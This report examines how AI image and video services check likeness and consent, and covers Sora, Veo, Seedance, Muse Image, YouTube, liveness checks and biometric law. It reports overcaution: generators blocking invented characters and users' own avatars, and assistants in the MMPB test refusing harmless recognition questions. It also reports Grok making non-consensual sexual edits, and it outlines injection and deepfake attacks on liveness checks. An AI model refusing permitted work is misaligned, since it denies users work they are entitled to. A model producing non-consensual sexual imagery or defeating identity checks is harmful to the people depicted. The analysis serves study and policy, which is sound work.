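The YouTuber Justine Ezarik had opened her Sora cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. In Sora's first hours, an account called "JustineLover" posted clips of her getting splattered with sticky white liquid. This was not a case of a missed face or missing permission. The account was later removed. Ezarik told the Washington Post that she monitored how people used her cameo so she could delete anything that crossed a line.

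Sora correctly identified her and found that she had given permission. But she could only keep the cameo to herself, share it with friends or open it to everyone. She could not allow funny videos while ruling out sexual ones. OpenAI later added an option to refuse embarrassing situations, which addresses this problem. A service that offers such limits still has to judge whether a video breaks them, and a clip can be sexual in effect without any nudity for a filter to detect.

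### Invented people refused

Journalists pay much less attention to the opposite error, where a check blocks a synthetic face as a real person's, because the person harmed is usually a customer who can't finish a video. The evidence comes mostly from complaints on Google's developer forum that nobody has independently checked. They show fairly convincingly that false blocks occur, but not how often, since people whose characters pass have no reason to post.

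About a dozen posts in *Critical Bug*, a 2026 thread, complain about Flow, Google's video-making tool. The first describes how Flow refused a paying subscriber's entirely fictional characters with a message about "generating prominent people". Renaming the characters and rewriting their descriptions didn't help. Another user had made over 100 videos with one character before Flow began to refuse it. A third user had created a character in Flow itself, and within 24 hours the tool treated it as a prominent person.

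Some users could not depict themselves. One made three videos with their own avatar before the same error appeared. Another user's avatar worked for a while, then failed for about three weeks. That user joked, "who knew I was a prominent person!" and said that Google's Gemini app still accepted the avatar.

The user who started the thread suspects that Google made its face matching or its text filter too strict. Google hasn't confirmed this, but it would explain why characters that had worked for weeks suddenly failed. The characters' faces were the same, so something in the filter probably changed, such as the match threshold or the list of people it looks for. The difference between Flow and the Gemini app also suggests that the cause is a product's settings rather than the face.

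Chance matches would also explain the complaint that trying again never works, because an invented face that resembles a celebrity will still resemble them on the next attempt. Video makes a false match more likely, because a character appears from many angles and in different light, and each shot is another chance to score above the threshold. Long projects are also more likely to be affected than single pictures. If each invented face has a 1% chance of a false block, a series with 20 characters has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked.

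Some of these refusals may have been correct. One user in the thread says that Google's image model has a "natural bias" towards drawing prominent people. If so, a character meant to be original could resemble a film star without the user noticing. A human reviewer could often settle the question by comparing the character with its closest match, but only Google can see the match.

Other refusals have nothing to do with recognition. In a 2025 thread, *So google Veo wont let me use images of realistic people*, a user in England wanted to use Veo, Google's video model, to animate characters generated with the Flux image model. Veo rejected the images with a message that users in that country could not upload photorealistic people. Google staff in the thread defended the company's restrictions as necessary to comply with the law and protect people's privacy and dignity. A filmmaker in the EU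 later described the same obstacle and asked Google to distinguish invented characters from real people.

The filmmaker's request is reasonable but hard to satisfy. The English user knew how to train add-on models of characters for Flux, but someone who had trained one on a classmate's photos would upload a very similar-looking file. A face search could rule out celebrities, but it couldn't show that the remaining faces belonged to no real person. ByteDance's February 2026 ban on "real-human-like" reference images for Seedance 2.0 blocked invented people for the same reason.

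The error messages don't always show which rule a picture has broken. In *FEEDBACK*, an artist reports receiving a message that Google's service can't create videos with "real people's names or likenesses", although the figure was AI-made and the prompt contained no name. The artist owned the rights to the picture, but the figure could still resemble a real person.

*Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* describes an advertiser who couldn't get Veo to animate an image, made by Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path. The error referred to "person/face generation", but the advertiser had found that Veo blocked any starting image with a child in it. The block apparently came from a child safety rule, so checking whether the faces belonged to real people would have made no difference.

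For pictures made with Google's own tools, a record of origin might help more than a better face recogniser. If Google can confirm that a character came from a text prompt with no uploaded photo or famous name, it could require a much closer match to a real person before blocking it. The filter would still catch an obvious copy of a film star. This wouldn't help the English user, whose characters came from another company's model, or Xerost, whose licensed celebrity the filter had correctly recognised.

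### Which failures were about recognition?

In the table, we treat the user reports as accurate. "Better face recognition" means software that makes fewer errors when it compares a face with a gallery.

| Case | Decision that failed | Would better face recognition have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's edits of ordinary people's photos, winter 2025–26 | Making sexual edits without checking consent | No, the people were evidently real and mostly in no gallery |
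| Grok in Reuters's tests, January 2026 | Continuing after the user said that the person had not agreed | No |
| Deepfakes of famous women on Grok, June 2026 | Leaving sexual pictures of well-known people online | Probably, if xAI had searched its stored images |
| Bryan Cranston in Sora, autumn 2025 | Failing to block someone who had not opted in | Probably for his face, but not for his voice |
| Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora, autumn 2025 | Allowing dead public figures by default | Not before the pause, but it could help to enforce it |
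| Justine Ezarik's cameo in Sora, autumn 2025 | Treating general permission as permission for sexual clips | No |
| Original characters and users' avatars in Flow, 2026 (user reports) | Treating them as prominent people | Probably, if false face matches were the cause |
| AI-made portraits in Veo, 2025 (user reports) | Refusing every realistic face in some countries | Not unless Google also changed the rule |
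| Grandfather and grandson in Veo 3.1 (user report) | Refusing a harmless picture that included a child | No |

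## Can a person prove that a face is theirs and that they consent?

Face recognition can't show that a person consents, so a service needs another way to handle consent. It can take the uploader's word, ask the person in the picture to enrol, or use anyone's likeness unless that person objects. Companies tried all three between September 2025 and July 2026, and some of the systems have closed.

### Taking the uploader's word

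When Sora launched, OpenAI tried to block all videos of real people except users who had registered their own faces. In March 2026 it began letting users make videos from photos of family and friends, as long as the uploader attested that everyone in the photo had agreed.

An attestation, in which the uploader ticks a box to confirm that they have consent to use the face, costs the service almost nothing and requires no stored face data. It works for people who would never open an account, such as a grandfather who is happy to appear in a birthday video. If the uploader lied, the service has a clear reason to ban them. But a user who wants to humiliate a former partner can tick the box as easily as anyone else, and an honest user may wrongly assume that a friend won't mind.

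OpenAI partly made up for this by putting tighter limits on videos made from uploaded photos than on videos of people who had registered themselves, and still tighter limits on photos of children and anyone who looked young. This is sensible, because a false attestation does much less damage if it only lets the user make a harmless video. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often users attested falsely, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that the post includes no external evaluation of the safeguards.

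Many Sora videos carried a watermark with the creator's name, which discourages abuse only if the name leads to a real person. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, quotes Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, who favours making users of such platforms sign in with verified identification. He accepts that users would lose their anonymity. Verified sign-in would make lying riskier, but it wouldn't show whether the person in the photo had agreed.

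### Using a face unless its owner objects

In July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant. Users could put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by tagging the account in a prompt. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta didn't notify the people depicted, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

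Bradbury (2026) explains in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* that the opt-out was in Instagram's "Sharing and reuse" menu. Meta was still rolling out the feature, so some people might not have had the setting yet. Opting out also did not affect pictures that other users had already made.

With tagging, the user named the account, so Meta knew whose setting to check without using face recognition. But a public account often contains photos of friends and relatives who may have private accounts or none at all, and Meta can't learn what they want from the account owner's setting.

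Meta said it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content. Having the feature on by default also makes it useful from the first day, since few people would switch it on themselves. The account holders had chosen to make their photos public, but letting strangers see a photo is different from agreeing to appear in new pictures that strangers create. And if people don't know that a setting exists, leaving it on isn't evidence of what they want. OpenAI could defend its opt-out for public figures as a protection for satire, but that argument hardly applies to a schoolteacher with a public Instagram account.

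The talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent", and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta replied that the feature had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Meta dropped the feature on July 10, three days after the launch (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Reuters).

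Muse Image itself is still available. It edits existing photos and combines several into one picture, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). A user could still save a photo from a public account and upload it by hand, unless Meta checks uploads in a way the post doesn't mention.

### Enrolling in Sora

Sora's cameo feature, later renamed "characters", had users record themselves in the app, which scanned their face and ran a liveness check. As part of this, they had to read out a sequence of numbers, according to Willison (2025). The recording gave the model the data it needed to depict them and gave OpenAI evidence that they had taken part.

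They then chose who could use the cameo. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the choices when OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters as "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" and "Everyone". People could also see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete or report it. This is a big advantage over an attestation, because someone whose friend uploads a photo of them may never find out about the video.

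OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in April 2026 and planned to end outside developers' access on September 24. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* also says that it will permanently delete users' Sora data, after a final export period if it can offer one. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring the product back. If OpenAI has deleted the cameos by the time Sora returns, people will presumably have to enrol again.

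### ByteDance's procedure, step by step

ByteDance still uses its enrolment process for the Seedance video models. In ComfyUI, the user uploads a portrait and runs the workflow, which returns a link from ByteDance. The person in the portrait opens the link on a phone or in a browser and completes a liveness check, which takes less than a minute. AI-generated portraits go through a separate route without enrolment.

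If the check succeeds, ComfyUI receives a Group ID for the verified person and an Asset ID for that particular image. The user can then put the image into a video. To add another photo or video of the same person, the user uploads it with the saved Group ID. ByteDance compares the new face with the original verification and, if they match, activates the file without another liveness check.

The instructions mention a face comparison only for these later uploads, but ByteDance presumably compares the live face with the first portrait too, since the check's stated purpose is to prevent impersonation. A reader of ComfyUI's announcement wanted to animate a photo of their grandmother and asked whether they could verify it by showing their own face to the webcam. If that worked, the check would be almost worthless, because any user could enrol any stranger's portrait.

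The later comparison can make the usual errors of face verification. The system is very unlikely to accept a random stranger's photo under the Group ID of a user who enrolled honestly, but it might well accept an identical twin's. A false non-match is less serious, because the person, if available, can repeat the liveness check.

The person who runs the workflow gets the Group ID, so a producer who enrols an actor this way can keep making videos without asking the actor again. ComfyUI's instructions include no step for the actor to limit the uses, see the results or withdraw. ByteDance may offer such controls elsewhere, but Sora included them in the feature itself.

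According to its documentation, ComfyUI still required the check in late August 2026. APIYI, which resells access to the models, applies the same requirement to the newer Seedance 2.5. But CapCut offered no way to enrol when it introduced Seedance 2.0.

### Is there a live person at the camera?

Anyone can download a photo of an actress, so a matching photo is poor evidence that she is the person enrolling. Services therefore add a liveness check. Some checks only analyse the recording for signs of a fake, such as the flatness of a printed photo, the pixel pattern of a screen or an unnatural reflection from the skin. Others ask the person to do something unpredictable, such as read out six random digits, which an old recording has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A fake that responds in real time is harder to stop because it can also read out the digits.

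Attackers can interfere at two points. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a phone screen or a mask. The camera films a physical object, so the recording may contain traces of it, like glare from the screen or the edge of the paper.

In an injection attack, a prepared video replaces the camera's data before it reaches the checking software. A detector that looks for signs of a filmed screen or sheet of paper can miss this attack because it involves neither. To stop it, the service needs evidence that the data came from a genuine camera and an unmodified app. Such evidence is usually harder to get from a web browser, which ByteDance's procedure allows, than from a phone app.

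The two kinds of attack need separate tests. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test defences against presentation attacks. It uses two error rates, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\mathrm{APCER}=\frac{\text{fakes accepted}}{\text{fakes presented}}\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{real people rejected}}{\text{real people tested}}$$

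As with face matching, a stricter setting lowers one rate and raises the other. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of fake, because a detector might stop every printed photo and miss most masks. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a vendor's statement that its product "was tested to ISO 30107-3" means little without the results. The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

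In 2023, NIST tested 82 software detectors on nine types of presentation attack, and none caught every type. Detectors have probably improved since then, but so have fakes, and the test didn't cover injection attacks.

If software rejects all 150 printed photos in a test, its true APCER for printed photos could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, an attacker with one attempt would nearly always fail, but the chance of at least one success would be just under 10% with five independent attempts and about 64% with 50 (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). A service should therefore limit retries as well as choose good software.

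Neither OpenAI's posts about Sora nor ComfyUI's documentation gives either error rate for the checks they describe. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, told Ostrovsky that within 24 hours it had passed Sora's check while posing as several well-known people. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and said it was continually strengthening Sora's protections.

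A false enrolment can be worse than none. OpenAI blocked videos of public figures unless they had registered, so an impostor who registered as a film star would remove the block on the star's face. The impostor would also control the permissions and receive the drafts. A service could compare each new enrolment with a gallery of celebrities and send any match to a human reviewer, but this wouldn't help a private person.

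### Finding fakes after publication

Enrolling in one company's generator has no effect on videos made with another's. YouTube therefore offers likeness detection, which lets creators over 18 enrol to find fakes of themselves that other users have uploaded, whichever model made them. The feature is experimental and isn't available in every country.

A creator gives YouTube a government-issued ID and a short video of their face, and verification can take up to five days. YouTube then builds a template of the face from this video and the creator's own uploads. It searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of everyone enrolled, much as its Content ID system searches for copyrighted material. The creator sees a list of possible matches and can leave a video online, make a copyright claim or ask YouTube to remove it.

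The list may also include genuine footage, such as a clip of the creator's own video on another channel. Matching a face evidently works better than detecting AI alterations, so the creator has to work out which videos are altered. This is reasonable, because creators usually know what they have filmed. It also lets YouTube use a fairly low match threshold, since a false match doesn't block anyone's video.

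When a creator objects to a video, YouTube considers factors such as whether it is parody or satire, and doesn't always remove it. A court might weigh the same factors, but an image generator that has to decide within seconds can't weigh them nearly as well.

The main weakness is timing, because someone may watch or copy a fake before the creator sees it in the list. YouTube searches only new uploads, and only once, so it would apparently also miss a fake uploaded before the creator enrolled. In mid-2026, likeness detection covered only faces, although YouTube planned to add voices that year. Creators can report missed videos through the ordinary privacy complaint process.

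The table shows who has to act under each system and whether it still operates.

| System | Who has to act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of other people in Sora | The uploader attests that they agreed | App closed in April 2026 |
| Sora cameos, later "characters" | The person registers their face and sets permissions | App closed in April 2026 |
| Real people in Seedance through ComfyUI | The person completes a liveness check | Operating in August 2026 |
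| Public Instagram accounts in Muse Image | The account holder has to object | Withdrawn in July 2026 after three days |
| YouTube likeness detection | The person enrols and reviews matches | Experimental in June 2026 |

### What exactly did the person agree to?

Suppose an actor enrols and lets a friend make comic videos of him until the end of the year. For each request, the service has to check whether the face is his, whether the friend is the one asking, whether the video is comic, and whether the permission has expired or been withdrawn. It can check the user and the date almost perfectly against a database, and it can check the face using face recognition, with a measurable error rate. But a person or a model has to judge whether the video is comic.

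Rules that apply to everyone are easier to test than limits that each person sets. Before launching Sora 2, OpenAI tested its checks on prompts that asked for sexual content involving a person's likeness. The checks blocked 98.4% of the unsafe results and let through 97.6% of the acceptable ones. These results don't show how well Sora could enforce a personal limit such as "no embarrassing situations", because a comedian might enjoy a pratfall that would embarrass a judge. Sora's stricter setting also limited major changes to a person's appearance, which are probably easier for software to detect than embarrassment.

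A liveness check doesn't show whether the person understood the request or felt free to refuse it. An employee might follow a ByteDance link because a manager asked, without knowing what videos the company planned to make. To record useful consent, the service would have to state who wants to use the person's face and for what, then ask the person to accept those terms.

Withdrawing consent mostly affects future uses of a person's face. In Sora, people could revoke access to their cameo and delete videos made with it, but they couldn't delete copies that others had downloaded. OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, which might help confirm where a copy came from but wouldn't get it removed from another website.

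The right to withdraw consent at any time conflicts with the needs of commercial work. A private person should be able to change their mind about appearing in a friend's joke whenever they like, but an advertiser who has paid an actress for a year-long campaign needs some assurance that she won't withdraw after a week. A service could let people grant either revocable permission or permission for a fixed period, as specified in the contract.

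### Actors who have already signed a contract

Film producers often have written consent, and some complain that it doesn't count. One visual effects producer, commenting on ComfyUI's announcement, called ByteDance's procedure completely impractical for professional work. The producer asked why an actor who had already signed a release should have to come in for a liveness check, and whether the actor would have to return for every new angle, hat or pair of glasses.

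The procedure is easier than the producer feared. The actor can open the link on a phone, so they shouldn't need to visit the studio. A new photo doesn't require another liveness check if the face matches, and good recognisers can handle turned heads and glasses. But make-up that ages the actor by 40 years might well cause a false non-match, and then the actor would have to help again.

The producer's stronger objection is that an actor may be willing to appear in a film but not to leave face data with a company they have no relationship with. Some laws also limit how companies may store such data. Under ByteDance's rule, an actor who refuses the check can't appear in the video, whatever the contract says.

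Google's Veo 3.1 has also blocked people who gave written consent. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, Ousmane_wodi asked for an exemption for a company whose videos would show only its own staff, who had all agreed in writing. Someone on the forum replied that this probably wasn't possible, but referred customers of Google's Vertex AI platform to their sales representative. Google Cloud's documentation mentions an allowlist for Veo, so a larger customer may be more likely to get an exemption.

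A signed release can set out permitted uses in much more detail than a liveness check, but an image service can't easily tell whether the signature is genuine or whether the signer is the person in the photo. A service could combine the two. An actor would enrol once, perhaps through a union or talent agency that already knows them, and the agency would confirm which productions have permission. A producer could then use the face within those limits without involving the actor each time. The service would have to trust the agency, but an agency has much more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous uploader does.

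### The dead and children

A dead person can't pass a liveness check, so someone else has to consent for them. The service then needs evidence that the person has died and that whoever consents has the authority to do so. Martin Luther King Jr. had a well-known estate that OpenAI could negotiate with, but an ordinary grandmother may have a dozen grandchildren who disagree about whether to animate her portrait. A face match can't show which of them should decide.

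Requiring consent from an estate would also rule out most historical figures, because nobody is authorised to speak for a medieval king. For the dead, it may be more practical to accept the uploader's word, limit what the videos can show and let relatives object. A user could abuse this by claiming that a living person has died, but the limits on sexual, degrading and deceptive videos would still apply, and the lie would be obvious if the face were recognised as a living celebrity's.

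A child can pass a liveness check without understanding what they are agreeing to. YouTube excludes children from likeness detection, and Meta let users tag only adults' accounts in Muse Image. OpenAI barred children under 13 from using Sora. It restricted how others could use older teenagers' likenesses, and applied tighter limits whenever its software detected a possible minor, even in a cameo.

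A parent could consent for a child, but the service would need to know that the adult is the child's parent. Parents may also disagree with each other, and the child may object years later to a video that both approved. Strict limits on all pictures of children avoid these questions but block some harmless pictures. They also affect adults whom software mistakes for children, as OpenAI's upload classifier sometimes did.

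### People who never enrol

Most people will probably never register their face with an image service, and many won't have heard of the services that depict them. Their protection depends on each service's rule for people who haven't enrolled. ByteDance forbids using a real person's face without that person's help, so people are protected without having to do anything. But this works only if ByteDance's software recognises the upload as a photograph of a real person.

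YouTube's likeness detection works only for people who enrol. When YouTube looks for enrolled creators in a video, it also scans other people's faces, but it immediately discards that data and says it can't identify them. This is good for the privacy of passers-by, who never agreed to a face search. It also means that a woman shown in a fake video gets no warning unless she has enrolled, and only people who own or manage a YouTube channel can enrol.

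Enrolling with every generator would be a lot of work for her, and each company would have to store data about her face. With a shared register, she would enrol only once, but a single false entry or security failure could affect her on every service that used it.

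## What do identity checks cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

An image service that generates any realistic faces can keep a particular person out of its pictures only by recognising them, which requires data about their face. Protecting everyone this way would require face data on everyone. People who don't want companies to use their faces may not want companies to store their face data either, and in many places privacy law lets them refuse.

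### Four designs

A provider can limit its gallery to celebrities or people who enrol, try to include the whole population, or do without a gallery and block all realistic faces.

| Design | Whom it protects | What the service stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities only | People famous enough for the provider's list | Embeddings of perhaps a few thousand faces | Private people get no protection |
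| Volunteers only | People who enrol | Embeddings of people who agreed, and often their identity documents | Most people won't enrol, and the service still scans everyone's face |
| Whole population | In principle, everyone | An embedding of every face | Anyone who controls the gallery can identify almost anyone |
| Block on all realistic faces | Everyone, but only against realistic pictures | No face data | It also blocks invented people and users' own faces |

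Getting the photos for a gallery of everyone lawfully is harder than storing the data. An embedding of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so the embeddings of eight billion people would need about 16 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, collected billions of photos from the web without asking anyone, and the Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet.

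A government could supply passport photos instead, but a system that can check any face against the whole population can also identify protesters or visitors to a clinic. It would also be poor at telling real people from synthetic faces, because nearly every synthetic face would match someone in a gallery that large by chance.

### When is a face embedding biometric data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical characteristics and allow or confirm their unique identification. An embedding that a service computes from a face photo to identify the person meets this definition, but the photo alone doesn't. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies.

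Explicit consent is one exception, and it covers people who enrol. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". Publishing a photo is not the same as publishing an embedding, so a provider might not be able to rely on this exception for a gallery of film stars. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, drew this distinction in its guidelines on face recognition by the police. A third exception allows processing for a substantial public interest, but only on the basis of a law. Legislators could therefore authorise likeness checks, with safeguards.

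The AI Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use of AI. This means searching a database to identify people without their active involvement. The category exempts verification, such as a liveness check followed by a comparison with one stored face. Searching every upload for celebrities might fall into it, although the legislators seem to have had cameras in public places in mind.

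Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers scans of "hand or face geometry" but not photographs. Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing what the scan is for and how long it will be kept, and get their written permission. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue over violations, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case about face templates made from users' photos.

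BIPA's consent rule has no exemption for famous people. A provider that stores embeddings of actors from Illinois would apparently need written permission from each of them, even if it used the embeddings only to stop others from depicting them.

### Scanning strangers to protect someone else

Even when a gallery contains only volunteers, the service has to examine the faces of people who never enrolled to find those who did. YouTube relies on consent to process enrolled creators' data, but for everyone else who appears in a video, including children, it relies on "legitimate interests", a general ground for using personal data under the GDPR.

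Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. YouTube's position therefore seems to depend on arguing that it doesn't use other people's scans to identify them. It learns only that the person in each discarded scan isn't an enrolled creator.

The EDPB took a stricter view of a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. In its example, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest it scans has consented too. An image service that scans all uploads could not meet that condition, because the people in the photos are usually not there to ask. The guidelines don't bind courts, and a court might give more weight to a scan that protects people than to one that identifies VIPs. But a European provider that scans all uploads without consent takes a real legal risk.

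American law may be less strict. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned them to suggest whom to tag. It turned each face into a "face signature", a string of numbers much like an embedding, and compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had switched on face recognition. It deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

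Zellmer sued under BIPA, and a lower court rejected his main claim because Facebook couldn't get consent from every stranger in a photo. The appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), in an opinion by Nelson, because the law protects non-users too, however inconvenient for a company. Zellmer still lost because the court found that a face signature couldn't identify him and so wasn't a biometric identifier. The court distinguished his case from an earlier one about the templates that Facebook had stored.

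The ruling seems to favor a service that scans uploads and keeps nothing on strangers, but it depends heavily on the evidence in this case. A Facebook product manager stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature, and the law firm Mintz (2024) thinks this was one of two points that persuaded the court. Zellmer mainly replied that signatures could predict age and gender, which doesn't single anyone out. The court also left open whether creating a signature for a fraction of a second counts as collecting it.

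Blocking all realistic faces avoids most of these problems, because the service only has to detect that a picture contains a face. The court in Zellmer's case treated detecting a face as quite different from identifying a person. Checking pictures made from text prompts also raises fewer problems than checking uploads, because an invented face isn't anyone's personal data. The service would still need a lawful gallery to compare the pictures with.

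### What a thief could do with a gallery

In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues trained a network to turn face embeddings back into images of faces. An attacker can train such a network without stolen data by running ordinary photos through the recogniser and teaching the network to recover each photo from its embedding. The attacker can then use the network to reconstruct faces from stolen embeddings.

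The researchers tested the rebuilt faces on LFW, the collection of web photos, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The recogniser matched 95.20% of them to the photo that had produced the embedding and 58.05% to a different photo of the same person. The second figure, already high in 2018, matters more for someone trying to pass as the victim in a new check.

Image models have since become much better at this. Arc2Face, published in 2024, generates realistic pictures of a person from only an ArcFace embedding. Someone who stole a gallery built to keep people out of generated images could therefore use it to generate images of them.

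The thief can identify the person without rebuilding the face, by running the same recogniser on named photos from social media and looking for the closest match. So even if nobody can reverse-engineer an embedding, the person isn't anonymous. A plaintiff who brought this evidence might do better than Zellmer did, at least if the company had stored the embedding.

### Protecting the stored faces

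People can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. One solution is for the service to scramble each embedding with a secret key, which produces a revocable template. If the gallery leaks, the service can replace the key and issue new templates.

A simple version multiplies every embedding by a secret table of numbers *R* that rotates it. Rotation changes the numbers but leaves the angles between embeddings the same, so for any two embeddings *a* and *b*

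$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a\cdot b$$

If a stored photo gives the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and an uploaded portrait gives (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.96. A quarter turn changes them to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their similarity is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Rotating embeddings doesn't reduce accuracy, and it takes almost no time, since an embedding of 512 numbers requires about 262,000 multiplications.

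The rotation is also fairly weak protection. Anyone who steals the key can undo it. Even without the key, someone who knows the original versions of about 512 rotated embeddings can usually calculate *R*, and they might get those originals by enrolling that many faces. Stronger schemes also discard some information so that nobody can fully reverse them, but discarding too much makes different people harder to tell apart.

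Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to calculate a similarity score. Boddeti tested this in *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) and found very little loss of accuracy. Each encrypted template was 16 kilobytes, about eight times the usual size, and each comparison took 0.01 seconds. That is fine for verification, but identifying a face among 10,000 celebrities would take 100 seconds at this speed, and identifying one among 1.6 million people would take about four and a half hours.

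Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti made the search much faster in *HERS* (2020) by compressing the embeddings before encrypting them, and searched a gallery of 100 million in 500 seconds. If search time is proportional to gallery size, searching 1.6 million people would take eight seconds. Users might accept that wait for a video, but a service with a million uploads a day would need more than 90 such systems running continuously. Encryption also helps little if the provider keeps the decryption key with the gallery.

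The most private option is to keep the face template on the person's own device, as phones do for face unlock. An actress's phone could check that a picture shows her and send the service only that result. This works well when she wants to use her own face, but it can't protect her from a stranger who uploads her photo, because his phone would need her template to recognise her.

The EDPB came close to requiring this kind of control in a 2024 opinion on face recognition for airline passengers. It accepted only systems in which the passenger holds either the template or the sole key to it. A likeness gallery could hardly work that way, because the service has to search it when the protected person isn't there. A regulator might accept more intrusion to protect people from deepfakes than to shorten queues, but the provider would have to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work.

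### Why assistants won't name a stranger

Many AI assistants decline to identify people from their faces. Otherwise a man could photograph a woman on a train, ask who she is and find her social media accounts before she gets off.

Some assistants are also this cautious about much less risky requests. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 23 multimodal models could learn to recognise people, pets and objects that matter to a user. Each model got a description or two photos of a person under a made-up label, then answered questions such as whether that person appeared in a new picture. Models evaded up to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people. All the closed models except Gemini evaded some. GPT-4o sometimes answered just "Unknown", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "cannot and should not" identify the person.

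The count probably misses some refusals, because it relied on standard phrases and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to describe the picture instead. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, if a provider uses a general assistant as a safety monitor, the assistant may refuse to say whether an upload shows the same woman as an enrolment photo, and the provider shouldn't interpret that refusal as "no match".

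A company can reasonably let a monitor identify people from their faces while refusing to do so for users, because a user learns far less from "blocked" than from a name. OpenAI did much the same in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to name the faces in DALL·E 3's test images.

However, if a service blocks only people in its gallery, a user can upload a stranger's photo to find out whether she is in it. If the error message included her name, the filter would identify strangers from their photos, which the assistant was meant not to do. A service can reveal less by giving the same vague message for every kind of block and restricting repeated attempts. These measures also make the service harder to use for honest users, who already complain that they can't tell why a service has blocked their invented characters.

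Article 9 of the GDPR applies to the processing and BIPA to the collection, even if no one outside the company sees the result. It is less clear how these laws apply to a model that recognises a film star from its training, without a stored gallery or a separate embedding for her.

### What likeness laws require

Most recent laws and proposals on deepfakes deal with publication, so a company can comply with them without building a face gallery.

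| Law or proposal | Status | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | No check required | Platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| US NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 | No check required of general-purpose generators | Removal after notice, including matching re-uploads |
| Denmark's change to copyright law | Government proposal of 2025 | No check required | People could demand removal |
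| EU directive on violence against women | Member states must apply it by June 2027 | No check required | Publishing sexual deepfakes becomes a crime where serious harm is likely |
| UK offences on intimate deepfakes | In force in England and Wales | No check required, but the user who makes or requests the image commits a crime | Sharing is a crime, and platforms have duties to act |

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the law's rules for platforms since May 19, 2026, more than four months after Grok generated large numbers of sexual images. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours or risk a penalty of $53,088 per violation. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) describes a website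 where the person can complain if the platform doesn't respond in time. The agency has also sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy.

A platform can find identical copies by comparing fingerprints of the files, without analysing anyone's face. This also avoids triggering biometric law. In Martell v. X Corp., one of the cases Biometric Update discusses, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a BIPA claim over such fingerprints because the plaintiff hadn't plausibly alleged that they measured his face. But if a user generates a new picture of the same person, it is a new file, and that person has to find and report it again.

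The criminal part of the law bans "knowingly publishing" such images, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. It doesn't cover someone who makes one and keeps it private. The other part imposes duties on services that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). That clearly includes X, where Grok's public account posted its pictures, but it may well not include an app that shows a picture only to the user who asked for it.

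The **NO FAKES** bill covers more than sexual images. Donaldson (2026) reports that it would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

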